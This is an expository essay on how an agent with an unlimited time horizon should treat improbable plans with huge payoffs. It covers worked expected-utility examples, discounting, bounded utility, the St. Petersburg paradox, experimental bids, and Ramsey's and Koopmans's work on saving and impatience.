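# How an agent with an unlimited time horizon should treat improbable plans with very large payoffs

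## The choice between safe and unlikely plans when time is unlimited

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that can deliberate and act) should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The standard advice is to multiply the value of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. This works well for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella or buy insurance, but it gives stranger results for a plan that will almost certainly fail but would be enormously valuable if it worked.

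A modest benefit that arrives every year can add up to any total, given enough years, so an agent that looks far enough ahead can calculate that a plan that will almost certainly fail is better than every sensible one. Decision theorists still disagree about whether an agent that acts on this calculation is irrational. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of views on how much one should give up for a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain.

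### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a fixed stock of resources and two ways to use it. The safe plan is certain to yield 1 unit of value a year for 100 years. The long shot takes the whole stock and has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding 1 unit a year for N years, starting on the same date as the safe plan. If it fails, the agent gets nothing and has no resources left to try again. A unit of value can be whatever the agent cares about, such as a year of happy life.

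Each plan is a prospect, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. To compare prospects, decision theorists give every outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If the agent's utility is simply the number of units it receives, the two plans come out as follows:

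- safe plan: 1 × 100 = 100
- long shot: 0.000001 × N + 0.999999 × 0 = N / 1,000,000

The two plans have equal expected utility when N is 100 million. Above that, the long shot has the higher expected utility, and at a billion years it is ahead by a factor of ten. Lowering the long shot's odds of success only raises the break-even point, which is 100 trillion years at odds of one in a trillion.

All of this depends on the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future it counts consequences. An agent that ignored everything after the first thousand years would value the long shot at no more than 0.001. A horizon is unbounded if it has no last date, and an agent can have one without living forever. Plus Magazine's *Life unbounded* applies the game theorists' idea of an infinite horizon to ordinary human lives, which certainly end but could outlast any limit set in advance.

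N is large in the example, but there is a reason to keep it finite. If success yielded 1 unit a year forever, with every year counting equally, the total payoff would be infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of it and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would then both have infinite expected utility, so we couldn't use expected utility to compare them. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss a related problem, in which an infinite future seems to imply that none of our options is better than any other. The puzzle about long shots doesn't require an infinite payoff, since 100 million and one years are enough to raise it.

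### Patience and ceilings

The calculation changes if the agent discounts later payoffs, meaning that it gives them less weight. The usual model multiplies a payoff by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a payoff that arrives in a year counts for 0.99 of its full value, and one that arrives in a century counts for about 0.37.

An endless stream of 1 unit a year is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The safe plan pays the first hundred terms of this series, which add up to about 63. The long shot is worth at most 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001, however large N is, so the safe plan is worth more than 600,000 times as much.

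If the discount factor is d and the long shot succeeds with probability p, its endless payoff is worth p / (1 − d), while the safe plan is worth (1 − d¹⁰⁰) / (1 − d). The agent therefore prefers the long shot only if it is patient enough (d is close enough to 1) that p is greater than 1 − d¹⁰⁰.

| Yearly discount factor | Safe plan | Long shot with an endless payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 0.0001 |
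| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.999999 | 100.0 | 1 |
| 0.99999999 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 0.999999999 | 100.0 | 1,000 |

The two plans are equally good when the agent reduces a payoff's weight by about one part in 100 million for each year of delay. Almost any discounting large enough for a person to notice rules out the long shot. At a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the long shot would need about a 63 percent chance of success to match the safe plan. But that factor also removes nearly all weight from payoffs a few centuries away, even from those that are certain. Whether there is any good reason to discount is a separate, long-debated question.

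The other way to block the long shot is to bound utility, which means putting a ceiling on it. If utility is unbounded, then for any outcome some other outcome is any number of times better. Giving extra years less and less utility isn't enough. An agent whose utility is the square root of the units it receives values the safe plan at 10, and still prefers the long shot once N passes 100 trillion. A ceiling of 10,000 on the original scale limits the long shot's expected utility to 0.01, however large N is. But Kosonen notes in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a bounded utility function with a very high ceiling can still recommend gambles that look just as extreme. Here, with any ceiling comfortably above 100 million, the agent would again prefer the long shot if N were large enough.

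### What expected-utility theory leaves to the agent

Expected-utility theory mostly doesn't determine which of these agents has the right utility function or discount factor.

Expected utility theory is a theory of instrumental rationality, the choice of means that serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes decision theories in general as formal constraints of consistency between an agent's ends and its means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of this kind and lists unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

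A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of success still counts as a means to its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that philosophers usually allow a means to have only some chance of bringing about its end, but a low chance can weaken the reason to take it. In the standard example, Professor Procrastinate has good reason to review a book but is very unlikely to write the review if he accepts the commission, so he seems to have less reason to accept than a prompt colleague would. Expected utility theory accounts for this by multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. This makes long shots a problem, because a large enough payoff can always make up for a low probability.

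The theory's demands take the form of axioms about preferences. In the version that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, there are four:

- The agent can compare any two prospects.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
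- Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, doesn't change the ranking.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. These utilities are derived from the agent's preferences, so they cannot serve as an independent check on them. Suppose we ask our agent for the lowest chance of a million-year stream, with nothing otherwise, that it would accept in place of the sure 100 years. The axioms allow it to answer one in 10,000, which would give the million years 10,000 times the utility of the 100, or one in two, which would give them only twice the utility.

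Decision theory also does not settle how patient an agent should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate, and it treats discounting as structure that an agent's preferences may have beyond what the axioms require. So an agent that weights all years equally, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and an agent with a low ceiling on utility can each be coherent, and they will disagree about the improbable plan.

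According to the theory, if the patient agent's utility equals the number of units it receives, and N is a billion, then taking the safe plan is a mistake by the agent's own standards.

Each prospect in the example, however, has at most two outcomes. Kosonen points out that standard axiomatizations typically require utility to be bounded, and that requirement arises from prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes. The axioms may therefore still require a ceiling on utility, but an example this simple can't show that they do.

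### What a long horizon changes

So far, more time has mattered only because it makes success worth more. It has two other effects, and arguments about improbable plans are mistaken when they confuse the three.

More time also allows more attempts. Suppose that each try at the long shot used one unit of the agent's stock instead of all of it, and had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. The probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which reaches one half after about 693,000 tries and 95 percent after about three million. For an agent that can make that many tries, a slow search may well be sensible. This doesn't justify staking everything once, since a failure in the original example leaves nothing for another try. More tries also don't help if they all share a flaw, such as looking for something that doesn't exist.

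The remaining effect is that there is no deadline. An agent that must stop on a known date has a reason to use its resources before then, because whatever is left over will be worth nothing to it. Without such a date it can always postpone. Imagine that each year's delay in starting the safe plan added one year to its length, so that the agent could have 100 units by starting now, 101 by starting next year, and so on. If all years count equally, every later start is better than every earlier one, and an agent that makes the comparison afresh each year never starts at all. No small probabilities come into this, and the plan is safe throughout. (Discounting at 0.99 removes the problem here, since a year's wait lowers the plan's worth from 63.4 to 63.1.)

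### What the charge of irrationality might mean

Most people would say that an agent which stakes everything on the unlikely plan is making a mistake. They could mean quite different things by this, and each claim requires different evidence.

Someone who calls the agent irrational might mean that its preferences are inconsistent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip observe in *Structural Rationality* that many standard cases of irrationality are inconsistencies, as when someone believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. The classic test for inconsistent preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. For example, an agent might be willing to swap the safe plan for plan B, swap plan B for plan C, and then pay a fee to swap plan C for the safe plan. After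 those three trades, it has the safe plan again but has lost the fee.

The patient agent in the example isn't vulnerable to this. It ranks simple prospects by a single number, probability times years, and such a ranking can't be circular. Any inconsistency must lie in more complicated choices. Kosonen describes a money pump against agents that give unlimited weight to tiny probabilities, but it uses a game with infinitely many possible prizes. A commenter on *Why I'm a fanatic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also holds that such agents are more prone to choosing options that are worse than others available to them. People disagree about how much this should worry an agent that will only ever face finite gambles.

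A different complaint is that the agent can foresee the bad result. Of a million agents that independently take the long shot, about 999,999 will get nothing, and every one of them could have had 100 units. In a more vivid case from Kosonen, a dying person has one year left, and the devil offers ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999 times the previous probability, then a thousand, and so on. Each offer looks clearly better than the one before, but someone who accepts 50,000 of them has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving to get a lifespan of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Stopping after ten trades would have given ten billion years with a probability of over 0.99.

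The devil's customer ends up with a prospect that it ranks above every earlier one, and then almost certainly dies. This differs from a money pump, whose victim ends up with something it ranks below what it had. The customer can reply that its calculation already included the odds. But it can't use the traditional defence that maximizing expected utility does better in the long run, because an agent that stakes everything on a single try has no long run over which results could average out. Still, a predictable loss can't be enough to make a choice irrational. Someone who insures a house against fire can predict that she will lose the premium, and few people would call her irrational. Anyone who objects to the long shot because it predictably loses needs to explain how it differs from insurance.

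Fanaticism, as philosophers use the term, is the thesis that a large enough prize can always justify a gamble, however unlikely it is to pay off. People who object to it might mean only that its verdicts are very hard to believe. Kosonen's example is a choice between a charity that saves one life for certain and a charity that has one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so the standard rule of maximising expected value favours it. *Lifespan Dilemma*, by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes an agent that will probably live for an immense time but can exchange that prospect for near-certain death and one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of living unimaginably longer. Tarsney compares 100 good years for certain with a gamble that has one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of paying off, and grants that intuition clearly favours the opponents of fanaticism.

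It is less clear how much such reactions prove. People who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a very small chance of death. People deal with one-in-a-million risks every day, but not with risks of one in 10¹⁰⁰, so intuitions about the second may be a poor guide to the first. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, agrees that the verdicts seem fanatical, but argues that anyone who denies them all must give up either the transitivity of "morally better than" or even a weak principle about trading probability against payoff. Many people find those consequences hard to believe too.

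## From 1713: the St. Petersburg game and limits on utility

In September 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli sent five problems about games of chance to his colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort. The last was to find what a player can expect to win if someone rolls a die until a six comes up and the prize doubles with every roll. Montmort answered that such problems "have no difficulty", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he never did the calculation. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin. In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed the coin version in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name.

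Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so Paul's expected winnings are:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

With enough terms, this sum exceeds any finite number. If Paul maximizes expected money, he should give everything he owns for a ticket, even though three times out of four he will win no more than 2 ducats.

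For the expected value to be infinite, the prizes have to grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. Another of Nicolaus's problems had prizes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which also have no upper limit, but with a coin their expected value is only 2. In the St. Petersburg game, the prize doubles each time its probability halves, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value. The roughly one-in-two-million chance of winning about a million ducats on toss 21 adds exactly as much as the even chance of winning 1 ducat on the first.

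### Bernoulli's price and Cramer's

Daniel Bernoulli's answer was that a ducat matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Suppose Paul owns 100 ducats. A free ticket is worth D ducats to him, where

log(100 + D) = ½ log 101 + ¼ log 102 + ⅛ log 104 + …

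The right-hand side comes to log 104.39, so the ticket is worth about 4.39 ducats. The most he would pay is a few hundredths of a ducat less, because paying leaves him slightly poorer while he plays. Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* reports Bernoulli's figures as about 3 ducats for a player who owns 10, about 4 for one who owns 100, and about 6 for one who owns 1,000.

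Cramer had already suggested two solutions in 1728. In one, the utility of a sum is its square root. The expected utility of the game is then ½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … ≈ 1.71, which is the utility of about 2.9 ducats. In the other, money beyond 2²⁴ ducats, or nearly 17 million, adds no utility. The first 24 tosses contribute half a ducat each and all the later ones together contribute 1, so the game is worth 13 ducats.

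Neugebauer's objection to the second solution is that people would still choose twice 17 million over 17 million, if only for their children. But utility can have an upper limit and still always increase with money. If x ducats have utility 100x / (x + 1,000), for example, every extra ducat adds utility, but the total never reaches 100.

Nicolaus objected to his cousin's theory in 1732, replying that a fair price has to be fair to Peter as well, so it can't depend on how much pleasure Paul would get from the money. He preferred to count very small probabilities as zero, an idea later writers took up. His point about fairness is good, but it concerns what the players owe each other. Whether Paul would be irrational to buy a ticket depends on Paul's own goals.

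### Menger's faster prizes

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that Bernoulli's solution works only for the particular prizes in the original game. Suppose Peter instead pays e² ducats if the game ends on the first toss, e⁴ on the second, e⁸ on the third and e¹⁶ on the fourth, or roughly 7, 55, 3,000 and 8.9 million. The logarithms of these prizes are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Multiplying each by its probability gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and expected utility is infinite again. (Paul's existing wealth only makes each term larger.)

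The same construction works for any unbounded utility function. For every n, there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and Peter can offer that prize on toss n. For instance, if an agent values a stretch of life at the square root of its length in years, Peter can offer it 4ⁿ years.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, claims that mathematical errors in Menger's paper invalidate its conclusion about the logarithm. Peters prefers a solution based on how a gambler fares over time, which belongs with the theory of repeated bets. But the series does diverge for a player who is given a ticket, which can be checked in one line and doesn't depend on how Menger presented it.

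It is strange that an agent with unbounded utility prefers a ticket for one of these games to every prize the ticket could win. Whatever it wins, it would rather have a new ticket. The philosopher James M. Joyce calls this absurd for someone who values bets only as a means to their winnings. Denying that anything could be infinitely good does not solve the problem, because every prize in these games is finite.

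Alan Hájek and Harris Nover are among the few who accept the conclusion. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from shortened games that Peter calls off after ten tosses, eleven, twelve and so on. Each shortened game is worth more than the one before, with no upper limit, and the full game is worth at least as much as any of them. So an agent that accepts these comparisons should be willing to pay any finite amount to play the full game.

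Another response is that nobody could really offer the game. Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers it is a liar, because no bank is indefinitely large. However, Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that if Paul gives any positive probability to Peter's promise being honest, the expected utility of accepting it is still infinite.

The agent then has the same trouble as with endless payoffs. A plan with an even chance of leading to such a game and a plan with one chance in a billion both have infinite expected utility. The agent will have trouble ranking its options unless it is certain that most of them could never lead to such a game or anything like it.

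### The axioms behind the ceiling

The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1970 that a rational agent's utility must be bounded, since otherwise the paradox returns. Neugebauer adds that Arrow needed the bound for a complete ordering of all prospects, and that utility had to have a lower bound for losses as well as an upper bound for gains.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, holds that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also imply a ceiling on utility. They do so only if they cover prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes, and the safe plan and the long shot each have finitely many.

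Suppose that the axioms do cover such prospects, and that the agent's utility is unbounded. One of the prospects it must rank is then a game of Menger's kind, which we can call S. The contradiction arises as follows:

- The agent prefers S to any single outcome B. A shortened version of S, stopped after enough tosses, already has a higher expected utility than B, and the full game is at least as good as the shortened one. (This step assumes that improving some of a prospect's prizes never makes it worse.)
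- The same is true of a gamble that gives S with some small positive probability and nothing otherwise. However small the probability is, a long enough shortened version of S makes the gamble better than B.
- If the agent prefers B to nothing, it ranks B between nothing and S. The third axiom, usually called continuity, requires some gamble between those two to be exactly as good as B. But every gamble with a chance of S is better than B, and a gamble with no chance of S is simply nothing, which is worse.

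So completeness and continuity, applied to infinite prospects, require utility to be bounded. An agent that wants to keep unbounded utility can either refuse to rank S or rank it and give up continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the second option as a possible view, on which being offered the game is a reason to reject the continuity axiom.

*Utility need not be bounded*, an essay that constructs an alternative to the usual axioms, also objects that someone who prefers a set of axioms because they imply a ceiling on utility needs some other reason to believe in the ceiling. Otherwise the argument is circular. This seems right. The derivation shows that an agent can't have everything it might want, but not which item to give up. An agent that will only ever face finite prospects could reasonably ignore the problem, but the contagion argument makes it hard for any agent to be sure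 that it is in that position.

### A long and happy life

In *The St. Petersburg paradox* (1977), the economist and game theorist Robert Aumann argued for bounded utility without relying on a game with infinitely many outcomes. Lehmann summarizes the argument in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*. Suppose a person is certain to have a long and happy life. If utility is unbounded, then for any probability λ above zero, some outcome is so good that the person would give up this life for a chance λ of getting it, with immediate death otherwise. If death has utility 0 and the life has utility L, any outcome worth more than L/λ is good enough. If the chance is one in a billion, the outcome has to be worth more than a billion such lives.

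Aumann thought it very unreasonable to accept such a gamble. If the prize had to be money, it would be plausible that nothing could be that good, but Aumann noted that prizes can be open-ended activities, such as entering a monastery or doing research that might have spectacular results. For an agent that counts every year equally, the prize could be a happy life that lasts more than a billion times as long.

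The argument relies on the same kind of intuition as the devil's offers to the dying person, and again an agent can accept the gamble without contradicting itself.

Lehmann replies in a different way. The argument assumes that some outcome is better than a long and happy life by any factor one likes. If such a life already has infinite utility, and perhaps the greatest utility there is, no outcome will tempt the person to gamble it away. (If its utility is greatest but finite, utility has a ceiling and Aumann has won.)

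Infinite utility protects someone who already has the long life, but it gives someone who doesn't a reason to gamble for it. Lehmann considers a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery will either give the patient a long and happy life or kill them on the table. If the long life is infinitely good, the patient should choose surgery at any positive chance of success, even one in a googol. Lehmann says only that this preference isn't outright irrational, but it means accepting a long shot at any odds, which Aumann wanted to rule out.

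Infinite utilities also make ordinary comparisons harder. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, compare a coin flip that pays infinite utility or nothing with one that pays infinite utility or 10,000. The second is better, but both have infinite expected utility. They solve this with the surreal numbers, in which adding 5,000 to half of an infinite number gives a larger number. They prove that a suitably modified set of axioms supports expected utility with surreal values. Their result repairs the reply to Aumann, but it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't settle the St. Petersburg game.

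### What a ceiling does to long shots

Suppose utility runs from 0, for getting nothing, up to a ceiling M, and a safe plan gives utility u for certain. A long shot that succeeds with probability p and otherwise yields nothing has an expected utility of at most p × M, so it is worse than the safe plan whenever p is below u/M, however large its payoff. If failure leaves the agent with some other utility f, the threshold becomes (u − f) / (M − f), so a long shot that could do damage needs a higher probability of success.

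The table below shows how the threshold depends on the ceiling for the agent whose safe plan is worth 100 units. The last column gives the value of the St. Petersburg game when its prizes are worth 1, 2, 4, … units of utility until they reach the ceiling.

| Ceiling M | Sure 100 beats any long shot with odds below | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 7.6 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 11.0 |
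| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 15.9 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 20.9 |

Almost any ceiling on utility makes the game harmless, because doubling the ceiling adds only about half a unit to the game's value. An agent with a ceiling of a trillion units would still refuse to give up 21 units for a ticket. But the same agent would exchange a sure 100 units for a single long shot, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the ceiling, because that chance is worth 1,000 units to it.

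The axioms require utility to have a ceiling, but it can be as high as the agent likes. So they can't show that a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of success is a mistake. An argument against that plan needs a reason for a low ceiling, and critics of bounded utility have since identified problems with low ceilings.

The threshold also falls as the safe plan's value falls, and a ceiling never makes the agent treat a small probability as zero. An agent whose best safe plan is worth 0.001 units and whose ceiling is 10,000 may take a chance of one in five million, because it has little to lose.

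### What people bid

Philosophers have usually relied on guesses about what people would pay to play. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25; actual bids are much lower.

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, offered a real game with a first prize of $1 to 20 students at Duke University. A week beforehand, they gave each student $5 or $10 so that it would feel like the student's own money. They collected bids by auction, and the median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people, mostly readers of a newspaper article who had volunteered for surveys, made hypothetical bids. Their median bid was $1.50 and their most common bid was $1, although one person offered $50,000.

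These bids are too low for Bernoulli's theory, under which the game is worth about $6 to someone who owns $1,000. Doubts about whether the house could pay don't explain them either. Hayden and Platt also asked about games that stop after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses. The expected value rises from $2.50 for the shortest game to $8.50 for the longest, but the median bids stayed at $1.50 or $2. Hayden and Platt suggest that people bid roughly the median prize, which lies between $1 and $2 in every version. When offered 10, 100 or 1,000 plays, people bid more per play, as the median rule predicts.

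They also argue that the full game has no defined expected value, so no bid contradicts the theory and there is no paradox. That can't be the whole explanation, because the shortened games do have defined expected values and people bid well below those too.

In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine shortened games for real money, with a maximum of one to nine tosses. The prizes were 2, 4, 8 euros and so on, and a player won nothing if the coin had not ended the game by the last toss. Players paid with their own money for one randomly chosen decision. Each ticket cost 25 cents less than its expected value, so anyone maximizing expected money would have bought all nine.

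| Maximum tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (euros) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 | 6.75 | 7.75 | 8.75 |
| Bought a ticket | 87% | 87% | 80% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

Refusing the nine-toss game is easy to defend. A buyer loses money about 88 percent of the time, and a player with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would refuse it if she owned less than about 1,700 euros. But nearly half the participants also refused the five-toss game, which she would buy with as little as 65 euros. Unless those who refused it were very poor, they were more cautious than Bernoulli's theory predicts.

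Neugebauer's experiments point to another explanation. People were willing to pay the same amount for every version that allowed more than about six tosses, and he concludes that they neglect prizes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. In *Alternation bias and reduction in St. Petersburg gambles*, Kaivanto and Kroll (2014) used three experiments with real money to compare sequences of tosses with equivalent gambles that state each prize and its probability directly. If people treat the two differently, a low bid may partly reflect how they imagine a run of tosses.

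Low bids are therefore weak evidence for a ceiling on utility. A person might bid $2 because extra money means little to her, because she ignores unlikely prizes, because she looks at the median payoff, or because she misjudges how long runs of heads last. Some of these would be mistakes and others wouldn't, and we can't tell from the bid alone which reason she had. Even if everyone bid for the same reason, we would need a further argument to show that people choose well when they bid this way.

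Comparing bids can be more informative than looking at a single one. A game that stops after 15 tosses never pays less than one that stops after 3, and one time in sixteen it pays at least $16 where the shorter game pays $8. Anyone who always prefers more money should value the longer game more, whatever the shape of her utility function. A person who bid the same for both would be making a mistake by her own standards, unless she was rounding. Hayden and Platt's medians are some evidence of this mistake, although equal medians don't prove that any particular person made it. The mistake would be giving too little weight to an unlikely gain at odds people meet every day, and none of the experiments tested a one-in-a-million chance with a lifetime at stake.

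## From 1928: endless saving and the discounting of time

Discounting, like a ceiling on utility, can stop a payoff that lasts a very long time from outweighing everything else. But an agent needs a reason to care less about later payoffs, and the economists who first studied unlimited horizons doubted there was one.

### Ramsey's rule for saving

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lasts forever without changing in size or tastes. He refused to discount its later enjoyments, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible".

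Without discounting, many plans produce infinite total enjoyment, so the community can't compare them by their totals. Ramsey instead assumed a maximum obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and added up how far each year of a plan falls short of it. The best plan has the smallest total shortfall. Suppose Bliss is 8 units a year. A plan that yields 5 units, then 7, then 8 forever has a total shortfall of 3 + 1 = 4. A plan that yields 6, 6, 7 and then 8 forever has a shortfall of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so it is worse.

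Ramsey derived a simple rule from this:

rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment

Marginal utility is the extra enjoyment that one more pound of spending would bring. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a quick way to reach the rule. Suppose a family plans to save £300 this year. If it saves £1 less, it will need an extra 1/300 of a year to catch up, and will reach Bliss that much later. The family therefore loses 1/300 of the gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment. At the right level of saving, this loss equals the enjoyment from spending the pound.

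In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 gets 3 units of enjoyment a year from spending £200, and spending another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Bliss is 8 units a year, so the family falls 5 units short. It should save the other £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

The rule works only if there is a Bliss. In one of Ramsey's special cases, doubling consumption divides marginal utility by 2 to the power α, where α is greater than 1. Without discounting, the community should save 1/α of its income from capital, a share that approaches 100% as α falls towards 1. At α = 1, utility is Bernoulli's logarithm, which has no upper limit, so Ramsey's method no longer applies.

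### Koopmans's argument for impatience

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans took a more abstract approach. He asked what follows if a utility function that ranks endless streams of consumption satisfies a few general conditions. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five:

- Continuity: a slight change to a stream never makes its utility jump.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a difference.
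- Non-complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period doesn't depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later streams doesn't depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward doesn't change their ranking.
- Boundedness: some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad.

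Koopmans proved that any such function must be impatient. This is easiest to see when the utility of a stream is a weighted sum of the utilities of its periods. Stationarity then requires each weight to be the same multiple d of the one before. If d were 1, an improvement worth 1 unit in one period would be worth n units when repeated in n periods. Utility would have no upper limit, which contradicts boundedness. If d were greater than 1, the total would grow even faster, so d must be less than 1.

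The conclusion depends on describing every endless stream by an ordinary number. *Treating the Future Equally* (Cai and Nitta) quotes Koopmans's explanation that "there is not enough room in the set of real numbers" for all the levels of satisfaction an infinite future could bring. This limitation of the real numbers gives an agent no reason to care less about later years. An agent that cares no less about them can instead stop requiring a single number for each stream. Koopmans may have had doubts himself. *The Phelps–Koopmans theorem and potential optimality* (Ray 2010) quotes the economist Tapan Mitra's view that Koopmans was "quite uncomfortable with the result".

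An agent that accepts all five axioms can still be patient enough to prefer the long shot, so the axioms can't show that the long shot is a mistake.

### Plans that never pay out

Patience causes trouble even when there are no improbable plans. Suppose an agent's wealth doubles every period, the agent can spend it only once, and utility equals the amount spent. If the agent starts with 1 unit, it can spend 2ᵗ units after t periods. With a discount factor of d per period, this is worth (2d)ᵗ today.

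If d is less than one half, the agent should spend immediately, and if d is exactly one half, every date is equally good. If d is any higher, waiting always pays. At 0.99, waiting ten periods makes the plan about 926 times as good, and waiting an eleventh nearly doubles its value again. Like the agent that kept postponing its safe plan, one that always takes the better option here will never spend anything. (Later puzzles about a single choice with no best moment have the same structure.)

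Most agents can spend a little at a time, and value each extra unit less as they get richer. Suppose that the utility of a period is the logarithm of what the agent spends in it. The agent starts with wealth W, which still doubles, and spends a share s of its current wealth each period. The discounted total is then:

log(sW) / (1 − d) + d × log(2(1 − s)) / (1 − d)²

A smaller share reduces the first term, because the agent spends less now, and increases the second, because its wealth grows faster. The total is highest when s = 1 − d.

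| Discount factor | Share spent each period | Periods until it spends more than its whole starting wealth in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | never |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 7 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001% | 20 |

The best share to spend doesn't depend on how fast wealth grows. If wealth grew by 3 percent a year instead of doubling, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would still spend 1 percent a year, but would take 237 years to reach the milestone in the last column.

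As d approaches 1, the share shrinks towards zero. With no discounting, there is no best share, because a smaller one always does better in the end. These better and better plans approach a share of exactly zero, which is the worst plan possible, because the agent never spends anything and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Something similar happens in models of whole economies. Economists usually express discounting as a rate. A rate of 3 percent a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.97, and a rate of zero means no discounting. In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965), Koopmans studied an economy with a growing population. He found that the lowest rate at which an optimal path exists is zero if only welfare per head counts, but positive if each generation is weighted by its size. His *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975) gives the example of a population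 growing by 3 percent a year, which requires a discount rate of at least 3 percent.

Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why. A society can build up its capital and then use it for one great burst of consumption. The longer it delays, the more people there will be to enjoy the burst, so delay always increases the total benefit. The burst therefore never comes, and in the limit the society saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Ignoring everything after the first century doesn't solve the problem, because the optimal plan then includes what Koopmans called an "irrational and arbitrary pile-up of consumption" near the end of the century.

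Koopmans concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He thought we should work out what a discount rate would make us do before deciding whether to accept it. In another of his models, people depend on a resource that will run out. Everyone who lives before it runs out gets an equal share if there is no discounting, but discounting makes earlier people consume more and the human race die out sooner. Testing a principle by its consequences is sensible, but the lack of an optimal plan is weak evidence about what an agent should want, because an agent that cares equally about all times still does so when no plan is best.

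Shiell suggests instead ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls. Consumption has to fall after a splurge, so there would be nothing to save up for. The best remaining plan rises steadily to the highest level of consumption per head that the economy can sustain. The drawback is that more consumption no longer always counts as better.

Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, denies that people who refuse to discount the future would have to save without end. He doubts that ordinary investments pay off over many centuries, and asks whether we would be much better off today if the ancient Greeks and Romans had invested more. He also points out that if we ought to invest nearly everything, so should every later generation in the same position, and then everyone would always be poor, which no plausible theory could require. He grants that in theory it might be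 best to impoverish ourselves for small benefits to rich people in the future, but he thinks that in practice we would do the most long-term good by ensuring that each generation has a decent standard of living.

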